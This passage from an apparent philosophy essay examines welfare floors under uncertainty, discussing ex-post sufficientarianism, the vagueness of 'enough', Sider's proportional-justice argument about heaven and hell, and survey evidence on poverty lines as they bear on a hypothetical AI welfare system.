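Limits and action lines apply to one person at a time. To compare whole policies, sufficientarians also need to say how risk to many people affects the ranking. Suppose the floor is 50 and a worker has a 99 percent chance of a welfare of 60 and a 1 percent chance of 5. Ex-ante sufficientarians compare the worker's expected welfare, 59.45, with the floor and find no shortfall. Ex-post sufficientarians calculate the shortfall in each possible outcome and then average by probability. The worker is 45 points short in the bad outcome, so the expected shortfall is 0.45.

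Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2023), in *Ex-post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, develop the ex-post view. Let πⱼ be the probability of outcome *j*, and *u*ᵢⱼ the welfare of person *i* in that outcome. A policy is better the higher it scores on

Σⱼ πⱼ Σᵢ [*g*(*u*ᵢⱼ) − *g*(θ)],

where the inner sum covers only the people who are below θ in outcome *j*. The function *g* is continuous and rises with welfare. If *g*(*u*) is just *u*, the score is minus the expected total shortfall, and a more curved *g* gives extra weight to deep shortfalls. If two policies tie, the same sum over the people above the floor decides between them.

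This rule gives absolute priority to benefits below the floor, which conflicts with a standard method of evaluating policies. The method assigns each distribution a number for its social welfare and ranks risky policies by the expected value of that number. Adler and colleagues prove that no such number can exist if benefits below the floor have absolute priority and benefits above it still count.

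The proof does not need risk. Suppose the floor is 50, Alice is at some level *a* between 49 and 50, and everyone else is at either 51 or 52. For each *a*, social welfare must be higher when the others are at 52, so the two social welfare numbers are the ends of an interval. The interval for a higher *a* must lie entirely above the interval for a lower one, because no gain to the others can make up for a loss to Alice. The intervals therefore never overlap, and each contains at least one fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as values of *a*. But there are fewer, because an infinite list can include every fraction but not every number between 49 and 50. The social welfare number therefore cannot exist.

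The proof fails on a scale with finitely many levels and a fixed population. In that setting, a large enough finite weight on shortfalls can give the same rankings as absolute priority when outcomes are certain. But no fixed weight can do so for all risks, because a small enough chance of a shortfall will count for less than some gain above the floor.

*Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025, published version) describes two rules that avoid the conflict. One maximises the expected number of people who reach the floor, and the other minimises expected shortfalls below it. Both can rank policies by an expected value because they give no value to gains above the floor.

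A second result holds for every rule with ex-post absolute priority, including these two. Suppose everyone is certain to be at 50, and a new policy would move them all to 90, with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving them all at 49 instead. Everyone's expected welfare would rise to almost 90. But the policy creates a possible shortfall where there was none, so it is worse under all of these rules. Adler and colleagues regard this sensitivity to improbable shortfalls as a distinctive feature of ex-post sufficiency, though they acknowledge that it conflicts with making everyone better off in expectation.

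### The problem of tiny chances

Adler and colleagues model risk about future outcomes, whereas noise is uncertainty about how someone is doing now. The same formula works for noise if each *j* stands for a possible set of true welfare levels behind the estimates. A system that applied it would minimise the expected shortfall given its measurements.

Under normal error, everyone has some chance of being below the floor. With a floor at 50 and *s* = 6, the chance for a person estimated at 80 is about 1 in 3.5 million. Raising the estimate to 81 reduces that chance, and under absolute priority this reduction overrides every benefit that people would enjoy above the floor. Such benefits can only break ties, which hardly ever occur when error is continuous. Moving one person from 80 to 81 would then take priority over gains of any size to a million people estimated at 95, because their expected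 shortfalls are already so small. The system would also always have a reason to move someone from 85 to 86, so it could no longer use the floor to decide when to stop.

These verdicts depend on the tails of the error distribution, which are the part we know least about. No validation study could easily check how often an estimate of 80 is wrong by 30 points. If the errors follow a bell curve with fatter tails (a *t*-distribution with five degrees of freedom) and the same standard deviation, the chance of such an error is about 1 in 1,500.

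Perfect measurement would remove the tiny chances that come from noise. Others would remain if designers had represented vagueness by a bell curve, because that curve also gives some weight to a line above 80. Limiting the admissible lines to the range from 40 to 60 would remove those too, but it would require two exact end points.

*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) explains why assigning infinite negative value to leaving someone below the floor fails to implement absolute priority. In its example, a doctor must choose among three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but carry a 20 percent, a 1 percent and a one-in-100-million risk of killing the patient. An infinite negative value multiplied by any of these chances is still infinite, so the calculation treats the drugs as equally good. A welfare system built this way would likewise treat it as equally bad to neglect a person whose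 welfare is estimated at 20 or one estimated at 80, if either could be below the floor.

Huemer sets out the three options for keeping absolute priority. If it applies whenever there is any chance of a shortfall, it governs almost every decision. If it applies only when a shortfall is certain, it never applies, because under normally distributed error even a person whose welfare is estimated at 5 has a small chance of having enough. If it applies only when the chance of a shortfall is above some limit, actions that are each acceptable can together amount to a forbidden one.

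### Possible repairs

One repair is to return to the ex-ante view and compare each person's estimate with the floor. Someone estimated at 80 then has no shortfall, so their tiny chance of being below the floor no longer counts. But large chances are ignored too. If a hundred people are each estimated at 51 with *s* = 6, about 43 of them are probably below 50, yet on the ex-ante view all of them have enough. *Assessing risky social situations* raises a similar objection about climate change. A change that is sure to be harmful overall may not lower anyone's expected welfare, because each person may gain or lose depending on which scenario comes true. An ex-ante egalitarian would call the change harmless, even though they will judge the result a catastrophe by the same principle.

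Smith prefers to ignore very small risks, an idea he takes from *Moral priorities under risk (2020)*. People already do this when they drive to buy a friend headache pills despite the tiny chance of killing somebody on the way. It is hard to say which risks are small enough to ignore, because any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. With *s* = 6, the chance that a person's welfare falls in any particular hundredth of a point is less than 0.0007, so a system that ignored every outcome with a chance below 0.001 would ignore all of them.

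A designer could avoid this by ignoring errors larger than three standard deviations. With a floor at 50 and *s* = 6, people estimated above 68 would then be treated as having no chance of being below it. But someone at 67.99 would still have absolute priority over everyone above 68, because of a chance of about 1 in 135,000 that the error lies between 17.99 and 18 points. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal rather than merely improbable. An error of 4 points needs no special explanation, but an error of 30 points suggests that the instrument was broken or the person was lying. This fits how people ordinarily think about mistakes, but it requires the system to judge what is abnormal, and that word is vague too.

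Huemer's repair is simpler. It gives the reason to help someone below the floor a finite weight *W* and multiplies it by the chance *p* that the reason applies. The derivation of the action line uses the same approach, which combines easily with Knight's proposal to give extra weight to benefits below the floor. If a point of welfare counts for 5 below the floor and 1 above it, each point of a small gain to a person estimated at *m* has an expected weight of 1 + 4Φ((θ − *m*)/*s*). With θ = 50 and *s* = 6, this is 4.4 for someone at 44, 3 at 50, 1.6 at 56 and 1.000001 at 80. A tiny chance that someone is below the floor therefore has a tiny effect, and because the estimates are noisy, the expected weight falls gradually around the floor rather than dropping from 5 to 1 there.

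A finite weight allows benefits above the floor to outweigh a shortfall, and some sufficientarians regard ruling this out as central to their view. It also gives the system a reason to help people at every level of welfare. If interference has drawbacks, the system will still leave most people alone, but because the expected benefit is too small to justify interfering, not because they have enough.

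## Thought experiments about a judge with perfect information

When a welfare estimate has no error, it needs no safety margin, but a system still has to decide whom to help. Philosophers have studied this situation by imagining a judge who knows everything, usually God. Some ask whether such a judge could find the exact point at which a vague word stops applying. Others ask whether the judge could justly treat people on either side of that point very differently. A very capable AI system with a welfare floor would face both questions, because it might know people's circumstances almost perfectly and would still need a value for θ.

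### Finding the boundary of a vague word

Suppose a speaker who knows every fact walks down the row of 7,501 people whose welfare falls from 80.00 to 5.00, and answers the question "Does this person have enough?" for each one. *God's silence* (Paganini, 2010) describes the same test with a row of women whose heights run from 2 metres down to 1 metre. Ordinary speakers on such a forced march stop answering "yes" at different women.

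Timothy Williamson argued in 1994 that omniscient speakers would agree on where to stop saying "yes". He assumed that they are cooperative and use their discretion conservatively, saying "yes" only where the rules of the language require it. Because they all know the same facts and follow the same policy, they all stop at the first person for whom "yes" is no longer required. If that person's welfare were 51.27, a listener could write the number down. Supervaluationists, who trace vagueness to the rules of language, deny that there is any such number, so the argument refutes them if it works.

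Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, reduces the argument to a single borderline case. Dorr's example is a heap, but we can use Omar, whose welfare is known to be 50.00. Suppose we tell several omniscient speakers to say "yes" if and only if he has enough. If they all obey, either all of them say "yes" or none does. Dorr objects that we cannot assume they all obey. If Omar is a borderline case, a speaker who clearly says "yes" is a borderline case of obeying, and so is one who clearly says nothing. One speaker can therefore say "yes" while another stays silent, and neither has clearly disobeyed. We could define a cooperative speaker as one whose only motive is to say "yes" if and only if Omar has enough. All cooperative speakers would then agree, but there would be no fact about which speakers were cooperative.

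Hawthorne (2005), in *Vagueness and the mind of God*, asks what a supervaluationist should expect an omniscient speaker to say. As Paganini reports the argument, it is definitely the case that a cooperative God says "yes" to a woman if and only if she is tall, because otherwise he would fail to cooperate. Since it is vague where the tall women end, it must also be vague where God stops saying "yes". His "yes" is clear at the start of the row of women and gradually changes into something that is clearly not a "yes", with no particular woman at whom he stops. Dorr doubts that such mumbling would help, because nothing connects what counts as saying "yes" with what counts as a heap. On one reasonable way of making both expressions precise, the mumble is a "yes" and the object is not a heap.

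Paganini's own objection begins with Annie, who is definitely a borderline case of being tall. God knows this, so the most helpful answer is to say that she is borderline, which is different from a mumbled "yes". God could use further labels, such as "on the border of being borderline". But if the labels covered the whole row, there would be a last woman with the first label, and so a sharp boundary. The row must therefore contain someone like Mary, for whom no label is definitely correct. A rule of keeping silent about such women would not work either, because it would have to specify which women it applies to, and nothing definite is true of Mary that could go into the rule. Paganini concludes that God has no cooperative way of answering for the whole row, and that the thought experiment therefore counts neither for nor against supervaluationism.

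Paganini's argument depends on supervaluationism and on there being no sharp boundary at any order, but it identifies a practical limit. A system could honestly record that Omar is a borderline case and that it decided his case by stipulation, but it could not apply the label "borderline" to exactly the right people. A system might also refuse to answer for reasons other than a lack of information. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* describes a practice in which people use hoots and yelps to signal about fruit trees, and someone faced with a tree of 65 fruit has a reason other than ignorance to stay silent.

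Williamson's test would be easy to run on AI systems, but its results could easily be misread. A thousand copies of one model, given the same data, might all stop at 51.27 just because they are copies. Agreement between systems built by different companies would be slightly stronger evidence, though they could have learned the same habit from the same texts. Åkerman (2013), in *Forced-march Sorites arguments and linguistic competence*, warns that the simplest arguments from such forced tests are problematic even with human speakers.

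An answer about Omar is more accurately described as a decision. According to *Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003), speakers have discretion to apply a word to cases that its rules leave undefined. If the others in the conversation accept this use, the word then covers that case and similar ones. The system has much more discretion than an ordinary speaker, because a person whose contract it has just blocked cannot reject its use of the word the way a listener in a conversation can.

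### Sider's argument from proportional justice

If there is no boundary to discover, the judge might still draw a fair one. Sider (2002), in *Hell and Vagueness*, argues that nobody could do this when there are only two outcomes and one is much worse than the other. The target is a traditional picture of the afterlife:

1. Everyone ends up definitely in heaven or definitely in hell, and there are people in both.
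2. Everyone in heaven is much, much better off than everyone in hell.
3. God controls the criterion that separates them, and God is perfectly just.
4. Justice forbids very unequal treatment of people who are very similar in the relevant respects.
5. Every plausible criterion comes in degrees or has borderline cases, and people are spread along it without gaps.
6. So wherever the line falls, two very similar people receive very different treatment, which a perfectly just God would not allow.

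Sider calls the fourth premise the proportionality of justice and illustrates it with pay. If Sally works slightly better than Jimmy, it is unjust to pay her far more. For the afterlife, he uses a deliberately silly criterion, the number of obscenities a person utters. Under this criterion, someone in hell would have uttered just one more obscenity than someone in heaven.

Believers may answer that salvation depends on faith, and that people either have it or lack it. Sider replies that faith has borderline cases, such as a drunkard who sincerely repents every Sunday and relapses every Monday. God could give all the borderline cases the benefit of the doubt, but it is also vague which cases are borderline (higher-order vagueness), so he would still have to draw an arbitrary line. Admitting only perfect people would avoid this, but then nobody would get into heaven.

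Human institutions do draw such lines, and Sider accepts two excuses for them. College admissions officers, for example, lack complete information about applicants and have a limited number of places. Neither excuse applies to God, who is omniscient and presumably has unlimited room in heaven and hell.

Sider wrote about punishment, but *Sider's Puzzle and the Mormon Afterlife* (Miller and Haderlie, 2020) shows that his argument also applies to the distribution of goods. Mormon theology has three kingdoms in the afterlife, and even the lowest is wonderful. Miller and Haderlie imagine two brothers, George and Michael, who are equally kind but differ slightly in how stable their belief in Jesus is. Michael qualifies for the highest kingdom and keeps his family forever. George just misses it and is separated from his wife and children. He is not suffering, but the difference between the brothers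 is enormous. This version is closer to a welfare floor, which mostly distributes help rather than punishment.

Whether the argument applies to a floor depends on what the system does for the people below it. Suppose the floor is 50, one person is at 49.99 and another is at 50.01. If the system raises everyone below the floor to exactly 50, the first person gains a hundredth of a point and the second has little to complain about. If it gives everyone below the floor a benefit worth 10 points, the first person finishes at 59.99 and the second stays at 50.01. The system also treats the two very differently if it provides indivisible help, such as an operation or a flat, or gives absolute priority to people below the floor.

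### Whether a real boundary would matter

Epistemicists, who think that vague words have sharp boundaries that humans cannot know, could reply that if "faith" has such a boundary, God knows where it is and can use it without drawing an arbitrary line. Sider thinks no such boundary exists, and argues that it would not help if it did.

Sider imagines a row of mental states that leads from clear faith to clear faithlessness in tiny steps. Gallant has the last state that counts as faith, and Goofus has the next one. Even if epistemicism is true and the word "faith" applies to Gallant's state but not to Goofus's, it does not follow that anything of great moral importance separates them. Sider makes the same point about baldness. If he lost a hair in the shower and learned that this had just made him bald, he would have no more reason to lament that hair than the one he lost the morning before.

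Suppose a perfectly informed system discovered that "enough" begins at exactly 47.31. Its designers could then explain why they had not put the floor at 47.30 or 47.32. But the discovery would only show that the word "enough" fits a person at 47.31 and not a person at 47.30. It would not justify a difference in treatment as large as giving the person at 47.30 an operation and the other person none.

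A sufficientarian may object that "enough", unlike "bald", is a moral word, and that lacking enough means having a claim to help. Sider considers the parallel case of "lamentable". An epistemicist must accept that there is a first state of hair loss that gives someone reason for regret, but that state may be only slightly more regrettable than the one before it. Similarly, a person at 47.30 may have a claim that a person at 47.31 lacks, but the claim may be very weak. To justify a large difference in treatment, sufficientarians need the claim to be strong as soon as it appears, and no fact about the use of "enough" could establish that.

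Sider's argument is less convincing when the vague phrase is about justice itself. An epistemicist could say there is also an exact point at which God can send someone to hell "without violating proportional justice", given who is in heaven. Sider answers that the meaning of this phrase rules out a sharp boundary, so epistemicists should call it meaningless, like "slithy tove". That is hard to accept, since everyone seems to understand the phrase. His fallback is better and needs only the comparative claim that God is more just than a judge who would send Goofus to hell and Gallant to heaven.

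The fallback works if there is a better option, which for Sider is an afterlife with continuous grades. But a system that can only block a contract or let it go ahead will treat nearly identical cases differently wherever it draws the line. Almeida (2008), in *On Vague Eschatology*, points out that having no line would be at least as monstrous. If people are lined up so that each differs only slightly from the next, and neighbours must always share the same fate, then everyone goes to hell if anyone does. Sider's argument is therefore best understood as an objection to having only two outcomes. It gives designers a strong reason to look for intermediate outcomes, but it doesn't favour one line over another when there are no such outcomes available.

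An influential system might even be able to hold a word's boundary in place. *The omniscient speaker puzzle* (Domosławski, 2024) discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Sennet in which Barney knows how everyone uses "rich" and how this usage sets the word's boundary at $40,000. Whenever someone's usage would move the boundary, he arranges an opposite usage to move it back. Epistemicists usually explain our ignorance of a boundary by saying that it could easily have been elsewhere. Barney prevents this, yet Jessica, another speaker, still does not know where the boundary is. As one explanation, Domosławski suggests that she can only guess, and that the same method of guessing could easily have given her a wrong answer. Similarly, someone who correctly guesses that a tree has 10,000 leaves does not know that it does.

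An AI system that took part in millions of conversations might similarly stabilise the threshold for "enough" at 47.31. People still wouldn't know where the line was unless someone published it, and fixing the line wouldn't make it less arbitrary.

### Gaps between people

Dougherty and Poston (2008), in *Hell, Vagueness, and Justice*, accept proportionality but deny that very similar people ever end up on opposite sides. They argue that God could have created a world with a moral gap around the line, and would have reason to hide the gap because people might otherwise mistreat anyone clearly bound for hell. Sider thinks it obvious that morally relevant qualities vary smoothly. Dougherty and Poston reply that we see how people behave but not what they think and feel. Two men may commit the same murder for the same money, one with complete conviction and the other with doubts and deep regret.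 Our failure to notice gaps is therefore weak evidence against them, just as a camper's failure to see tiny insects in a tent is weak evidence that there are none.

They add that a criterion only needs to get actual cases right. If a rule for distributing medicine treats every actual patient properly, it does not matter that it would have treated some imaginary patients badly. This seems right for a welfare floor too. If nobody's welfare is between 48 and 52, every line in that range protects the same people, and nobody has nearly the same welfare as someone on the other side of the line.

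However, such gaps are unlikely in a large population. If a million people's welfare is spread evenly at random from 0 to 100, the widest gap between 40 and 60 will typically be about a thousandth of a point. In a village of 100 people it would be 3 or 4 points, but a change in one person's circumstances could close it. Miller and Haderlie object that keeping a gap open also conflicts with human improvement, because God could not let someone below it become much better without creating a borderline case. Relying on a gap from 48 to 52 would create the same perverse reason to stop a person at 47 from rising to 49.

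*Eschatological Cutoffs* (Corabi 2011) raises two other difficulties. First, to create a world with the right gaps, God would probably need to know in advance what every free person would choose, which is a controversial idea even among Christians. Second, a moderate gap does not justify an enormous difference in treatment. If one person culpably holds a dangerous belief with a confidence of 0.8 and another holds it with a confidence of 0.6, the difference is hardly enough to send one to heaven and the other to hell. Likewise, a gap from 48 to 52 removes the complaint about a hundredth of a point but leaves one about four points. A four-point difference could justify a modest benefit for the person at 48, but not absolute priority.

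Corabi prefers a line between having no unforgiven mortal sins and having at least one. Manny has none, Moe has one and Jack has 127. Moe is closer to Manny than to Jack if we subtract their numbers of sins, but Corabi suggests comparing ratios instead, so that one sin is infinitely worse than none and 127 sins are only finitely worse than one. He admits that the ratio comparison is a metaphor for a difference in kind, and that "mortal sin" and "forgiven" may themselves be vague.

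Corabi's line works best where even one instance changes a person's moral standing, and few components of welfare are like that. A person who slept outdoors on one night last year is surely closer in welfare to someone who never did than to someone who did so on 127 nights.

### Reserving the worse outcome for definite cases

Almeida rejects proportionality. On his view, a just God could send to hell only people who are irredeemably evil and not on any borderline of being so, and send everyone else to heaven. The last person in heaven may be morally almost the same as the first person in hell, but God can save only one of them. Almeida compares them to two people standing almost side by side, one just within reach and the other just out of reach.

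A welfare system could borrow the rule by imposing the worse outcome only on people who qualify for it on every reasonable reading. If the admissible lines run from 40 to 60 and going without help is the worse outcome, the system would help everyone below 60. This amounts to Timmer's suggestion of treating everyone in the overlap as below the floor. If unnecessary interference is worse, the system would interfere only with people below 40.

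Almeida's justification does not apply to a welfare system, though. God cannot save a person who is out of reach, but the system could help someone at 60.01 just as easily as someone at 59.99. Almeida also denies that there is a precise border between irredeemable people and everyone else, but a welfare system needs one.

Adding an intermediate outcome is another way to soften the line. Miller and Haderlie object that a third state between heaven and hell only creates a second border, and Joaquin (2019), in *Hell, Heaven, Neither, or Both*, also argues that ways of rejecting the two-outcome picture may face a new version of Sider's puzzle. Their objection weakens as the number of steps grows. If a system divides a single loss of 10 points of help into two equal steps, each border is worth 5 points, and with 20 steps each is worth half a point. The limit of this process is Sider's continuous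 afterlife, in which nobody can complain of being treated much worse than someone almost identical to them.

### Generosity, further goods and people's own choices

In a parable in the Gospel of Matthew, a landowner pays workers who arrived in the last hour as much as those who worked all day. The early workers complain, but they have received what he promised them. Sider considers a similar defence of hell, on which God does Goofus no wrong by being generous to Gallant if Goofus deserves hell. For a welfare floor, the defence would be that the system owed a person at 50.01 nothing, so they cannot complain about what it gave to somebody else.

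Sider answers that landowners have limited funds and that we do not expect perfection from them. It is also easier to accept arbitrary gifts to people who are already happy than arbitrary rescues from agony. When applied to a welfare floor, the defence also assumes that the system owes something to the person at 49.99 and nothing to the person at 50.01, which the critic disputes.

Almeida mentions a sprint in which the winner receives a large reward and the runner in fourth place, 0.002 seconds behind, gets next to nothing. Most people see no injustice in this, but runners choose to enter a contest meant to rank them, whereas people don't choose to be poor or ill. Dougherty and Poston note that people also accept lotteries for prizes that winners cannot share. Their acceptance supports drawing a sharp line between those who receive a scarce, indivisible good and those who don't, but it has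 much less bearing on a benefit that a system could divide.

A sharp line might also serve some greater good. Dougherty and Poston suggest that a world in which only the clearly damnable go to hell could be worth creating because of other tremendous goods in it. There might even be a maximum number of people God could admit to heaven without harming a greater good, which would fix exactly where the line falls. A lifeboat that would sink with a 51st passenger has such a limit, even if the 50th and 51st people are very similar.

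Most costs of a welfare system rise more gradually. Suppose helping each additional person costs everyone else slightly more than helping the one before, and the best place to stop is 47.00. Helping someone at 47.01 would then cost others only slightly more than it would benefit that person. The greater good explains why the system stops near 47, but it gives only a very slight reason for refusing this particular person.

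Miller and Haderlie think that Sider's puzzle depends on the outcomes being final as well as extreme. Their solution lets people in a lower kingdom leave at any time. They concede that this does not justify the first allocation, since it is objectionable to deprive someone of medical care and education even for a while, so they add that people go where they prefer to be. Two people near a border may have weak preferences for different goods, and each gets what they want.

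This reply works well for interference. A system could offer to block Omar's contract and let him decide, so he and a person exactly like him might be treated differently because they chose differently. The reply works badly for cash, which nearly everyone near the floor would accept. Regular reassessment also does little for someone whose welfare stays at 50.01, because a perfect instrument will exclude that person every month.

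### What greater precision exposes and repairs

Critics of precise measurement can point out that noise gives officials an excuse for treating similar people differently. With a standard deviation of 4 points, two people estimated at 49.9 and 50.1 are practically indistinguishable, because the chance that the first is really worse off is only about 51 percent. An official who helps only one of them can plead ignorance of their true welfare. With perfect measurement, the official would know when two people are nearly identical and still treat them differently.

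Noise in the welfare estimates also produces a rough kind of fairness, which disappears as the estimates become precise. If the system acts on every estimate below 50, someone whose true welfare is 49.9 has almost the same chance of receiving help as someone at 50.1. Random error therefore works like a lottery weighted towards people with lower welfare. The table shows what happens as the error shrinks, for a million people spread evenly from 0 to 100.

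| Error *s* | People on the wrong side of the line | People below 42 who get no help | Chance of help at 49.9 | Chance of help at 50.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 32,000 | About 340 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.5 | About 4,000 | None | 58% | 42% |
| 0.1 | About 800 | None | 84% | 16% |
| 0 | None | None | 100% | 0% |

As measurement improves, the last two columns look worse, but the other two look much better. With *s* = 4, about 340 people who are more than 8 points below the floor get nothing, often while people well above it receive help. By the standard of proportionality, excluding someone at 41 is a more serious wrong than treating people at 49.9 and 50.1 differently. A deliberate lottery among people near the line could restore most of the lost fairness without excluding anyone at 41.

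Measuring welfare more precisely would not make the location of the floor more arbitrary. Moving the line from 50 to 51 helps about 10,000 more people whatever the measurement error, though noisy estimates make it harder to identify them. Those people have a better chance of challenging the line if they can see that it excludes them, which is a reason to expose the arbitrariness.

Precise measurement could also settle the factual dispute between Sider on one side and Dougherty and Poston on the other. Dougherty and Poston's comparison with tiny insects depends on our being unable to see gaps that exist. If we could detect a gap of a tenth of a point and found none, that would be good evidence for Sider. A measurement error of 4 points would hide a gap from 48 to 52, because estimates for people on both sides would fall inside it. With an error of 0.5 points, the gap would be easy to see,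 and a line at 50 would misclassify almost nobody.

An instrument might also reveal a level at which people's prospects change sharply. Suppose people below 46.2 usually got steadily worse without help, while people above it usually recovered. Two people at 46.1 and 46.3 would then have very different prospects, and proportionality would allow the system to treat them differently. If the measurements had an error of 4 points, the same change would look gradual. We can't assume that such a level exists, but failing to see one in noisy data is a poor reason to rule it out.

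Precision helps most clearly by making graded treatment practical. If a payment falls evenly from the full amount at 40 to nothing at 60, an error of 4 points typically makes the payment wrong by 20 percent of the full benefit, while an error of 0.5 points makes it wrong by 2.5 percent. Raising people exactly to a floor also requires accurate estimates. When help can be divided, precision therefore removes the disproportion that Sider objects to, although θ remains a choice. When help is indivisible, the jump in treatment remains, and precision makes it easier to see.

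### Scarcity, predictable rules and actual AI systems

A very capable AI would resemble the omniscient judge mainly in its knowledge of people, and only partly even in that. Welfare has several parts, and perfect information about a life does not determine how much each part should count. Suppose a woman scores 70 for health and 30 for companionship. Her welfare is 50 if the two count equally, 54 if health counts for 60 percent, and 46 if companionship does. If all three weightings are reasonable, there may be no single true score for the AI to discover, and it could report exactly 50.00 only because someone had chosen the weights.

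The system would also have limited room. If a city has 1,000 free flats and gives them to the 1,000 people with the lowest welfare, the line falls wherever the flats run out, perhaps at 31.47. The next person in the queue can ask why the city has so few flats, but the shortage explains where the line falls, whatever "enough" means, because moving it up would require another flat. Limited room is one of the two excuses that Sider allows college admissions officers, and perfect information does not remove it. The excuse applies only while the shortage is real, so it would not cover a system that could build more flats cheaply or one that operates a floor for something as plentiful as advice.

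The other remaining defence is the value of predictable rules. God may need no supervision, but people need to be able to check an AI system and plan around what it will do. If the published floor is 50, a woman whose welfare is 49 can show that the system wrongly refused her help. If the rule were to help whoever seems to need it, she would have to argue with a judge who knows far more than she does. Publishing a line makes it easier to enforce but doesn't make it proportionate. Almeida assumes that everyone knows both the cut-off and their own score, and Sider's complaint about disproportion still applies.

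Predictability also favours precise rules in general, including those without a jump. A city can publish a payment schedule that falls by 5 percent for each point from 40 to 60, and residents can check their payments against it as easily as against a single line. A flat, an operation or a blocked contract can't be scaled in this way, and in those cases a published line is easier to check than case-by-case judgement.

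## Surveys and experiments on where people draw the line

The earlier examples used an invented range of admissible lines, from 40 to 60. Clark and Qizilbash (2007), in *Core Poverty, Vagueness and Adaptation*, looked for a real range by asking South Africans what a person needs to get by. They drew on the philosopher Max Black's 1937 suggestion that the vagueness of a word could be measured by how consistently people use it. A case is probably clear if nearly everyone agrees about it, and the range of levels over which answers are spread is a rough guide to the borderline zone.

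### The South African survey

In June and July 2001, interviewers questioned 941 adults in a township, a small town with its surrounding farms, and an isolated village. According to the summary of the project's report, *Poverty, Vulnerability and Vagueness* (2002), the team wanted to work directly with communities thought to be among the poorest in the country. Interviewers asked about the bare essentials a person cannot manage without, and repeatedly reminded people that "getting by" was different from "living well". They began with open questions, to avoid suggesting answers, and then went through a list of 20 aspects of life. Respondents said whether each aspect was necessary to get by and, for several aspects, chose the lowest level that would do.

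Clark and Qizilbash used two rules to turn the answers into a range. An aspect of life is core if at least 95 percent of respondents called it necessary. Twelve aspects met this test, including clean water, housing, jobs, education, self-respect and religion. A level is an admissible line if at least 5 percent named it as the minimum. As in Qizilbash's theoretical scheme, anyone who falls below every admissible line in at least one core aspect is core poor.

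| Aspect | Most common minimum | Lowest admissible line | Poor on every line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 9–12 years (39%) | 1–3 years (6%) | People with no schooling |
| Housing | House or flat (37%) | Shack (36%) | Homeless people and those in traditional dwellings |
| Water | Piped to the premises (67%) | Dam or standing water (5%) | People with no source of water |
| Work | Full-time casual job (46%) | Part-time casual job (17%) | Unemployed people |
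| Health care | Clinic or public hospital (78%) | Traditional healer, relative or friend (12%) | People with no health care |

People living in shacks are poor on some admissible lines but not all. *Core Poverty and Extreme Vulnerability in South Africa*, an earlier version of Clark and Qizilbash's study, calls them "extremely vulnerable", meaning that they are only one step above people who are poor on every line. The 2007 version counts people in traditional dwellings as core poor, because only 17 respondents said that such a dwelling would do. The earlier version ranks traditional dwellings above shacks and counts only homeless people as core poor. About a tenth of South African households lived in traditional dwellings, so the ranking of housing types matters as well as the location of the line.

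The 5 percent rule also makes some ranges very wide. Nearly four in five respondents agreed that a clinic or public hospital was the minimum for health care, but about 45 named a private doctor, enough to make that an admissible line too. So only people who see private doctors clearly have enough health care, and everyone who uses a clinic is a borderline case. An interval floor built on this range would leave most comparisons undecided, even though the respondents largely agreed.

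Clark and Qizilbash use the public's answers to set their poverty lines, but they accept that the percentages they apply to those answers are somewhat arbitrary. A 99 percent rule would leave no core aspects, while a 90 percent rule would include 18 of the 20. If a line needed the support of only 1 percent, hardly anyone would count as poor on every line. Because they round to the nearest whole percent, one more endorsement among 928 answers would have made family and friends a core aspect. They kept the 95 and 5 percent rules partly because these gave more plausible results than the alternatives, so their own sense of who is poor helped set the range.

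The totals were surprisingly high for such low lines. Clark and Qizilbash applied their rules to a national household survey from 1993, in which 29.5 percent of households had nobody in work. Since jobs are a core aspect, at least that many households were core poor. If none of them were among the 10.3 percent living in traditional dwellings, the total would be nearly 40 percent. The economist Stephan Klasen had averaged each household's scores on several aspects of life, using the same survey. By the stricter of his two cut-offs, 25.4 percent of households were "most deprived". A measure based on spending put 28.8 percent among the "ultra-poor". The core-poor figure is higher because one severe lack is enough to make a household core poor, whereas in Klasen's average a good house can make up for having no work. The earlier version of the study gave a minimum of 31.5 percent, because it also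 counted households in which fewer than a fifth of the adults worked.

### Answers and people's own circumstances

People who have lived with very little may lower their expectations, which economists call adaptation. A floor based on their answers would then be too low. The housing answers are consistent with adaptation. Of the 238 respondents who lived in shacks, 67 percent said a shack was enough to get by, compared with 26 percent of the 643 who lived in houses or flats. But about half of those who said a shack was enough lived in houses or flats themselves, so adaptation cannot explain all the low answers.

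For health care, Clark and Qizilbash found no such pattern. Of the people who had received no care during their last serious illness, 88 percent thought a clinic or something better was necessary. Clark and Qizilbash also saw no sign of adaptation in education, since the school-leaving certificate was the most common answer in every group. But each group named its own level of education more often than the whole sample did. Of the people who had never been to school, 11 percent said that no qualifications were needed, compared with 2 percent overall. None of this proves adaptation, because the survey did not record how long people had lived in their circumstances.

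Since the 1970s, some household surveys have included a minimum-income question, which asks for the smallest income on which the household could make ends meet. Richer households usually name higher figures. To get a single line from the answers, economists find the income at which households' average answer equals their actual income.

Suppose the average answer is $10,000 plus half the household's income. A household with $10,000 says it needs $15,000, and one with $40,000 says it needs $30,000. The answer matches the income at $20,000, so that becomes the poverty line. If answers rose by 60 cents instead of 50 for each extra dollar of income, the line would be at $25,000.

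A sensible reason for using this method is that it gives the most influence to people who know what life near the line is like. But it replaces a spread of answers with an average. Two households with $20,000 each may still disagree about whether that is enough, and the line does not determine which is right.

### Choosing a floor without knowing one's own income

Another way to reduce the influence of people's circumstances is to ask them to choose before they know what their circumstances will be. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, ran 98 experiments of this kind with groups of students, usually five at a time, in Canada, the United States and Poland. In most of them, the students studied four rules for distributing income:

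- Make the lowest income as high as possible, as John Rawls recommended.
- Make the average income as high as possible, as the economist John Harsanyi recommended.
- Make the average as high as possible, provided that nobody falls below a floor.
- Make the average as high as possible, provided that the gap between the highest and lowest incomes stays within a limit.

The group then discussed the rules and, in most experiments, tried to agree on one unanimously by secret ballot. The students knew their choice would affect their pay, but they did not know which of them would do well. A random draw usually decided each student's income class. In some experiments, pay depended on correcting spelling mistakes in dense sociological prose, a task the students had not yet seen when they chose.

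Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 78 percent chose a floor. Ten groups preferred the highest average, and only one chose Rawls's rule. The discussions suggest that the floor was so popular because students did not want anyone to go hungry but worried that too generous a guarantee would discourage work. One objected that with a floor of $18,000 people would not bother to get a degree.

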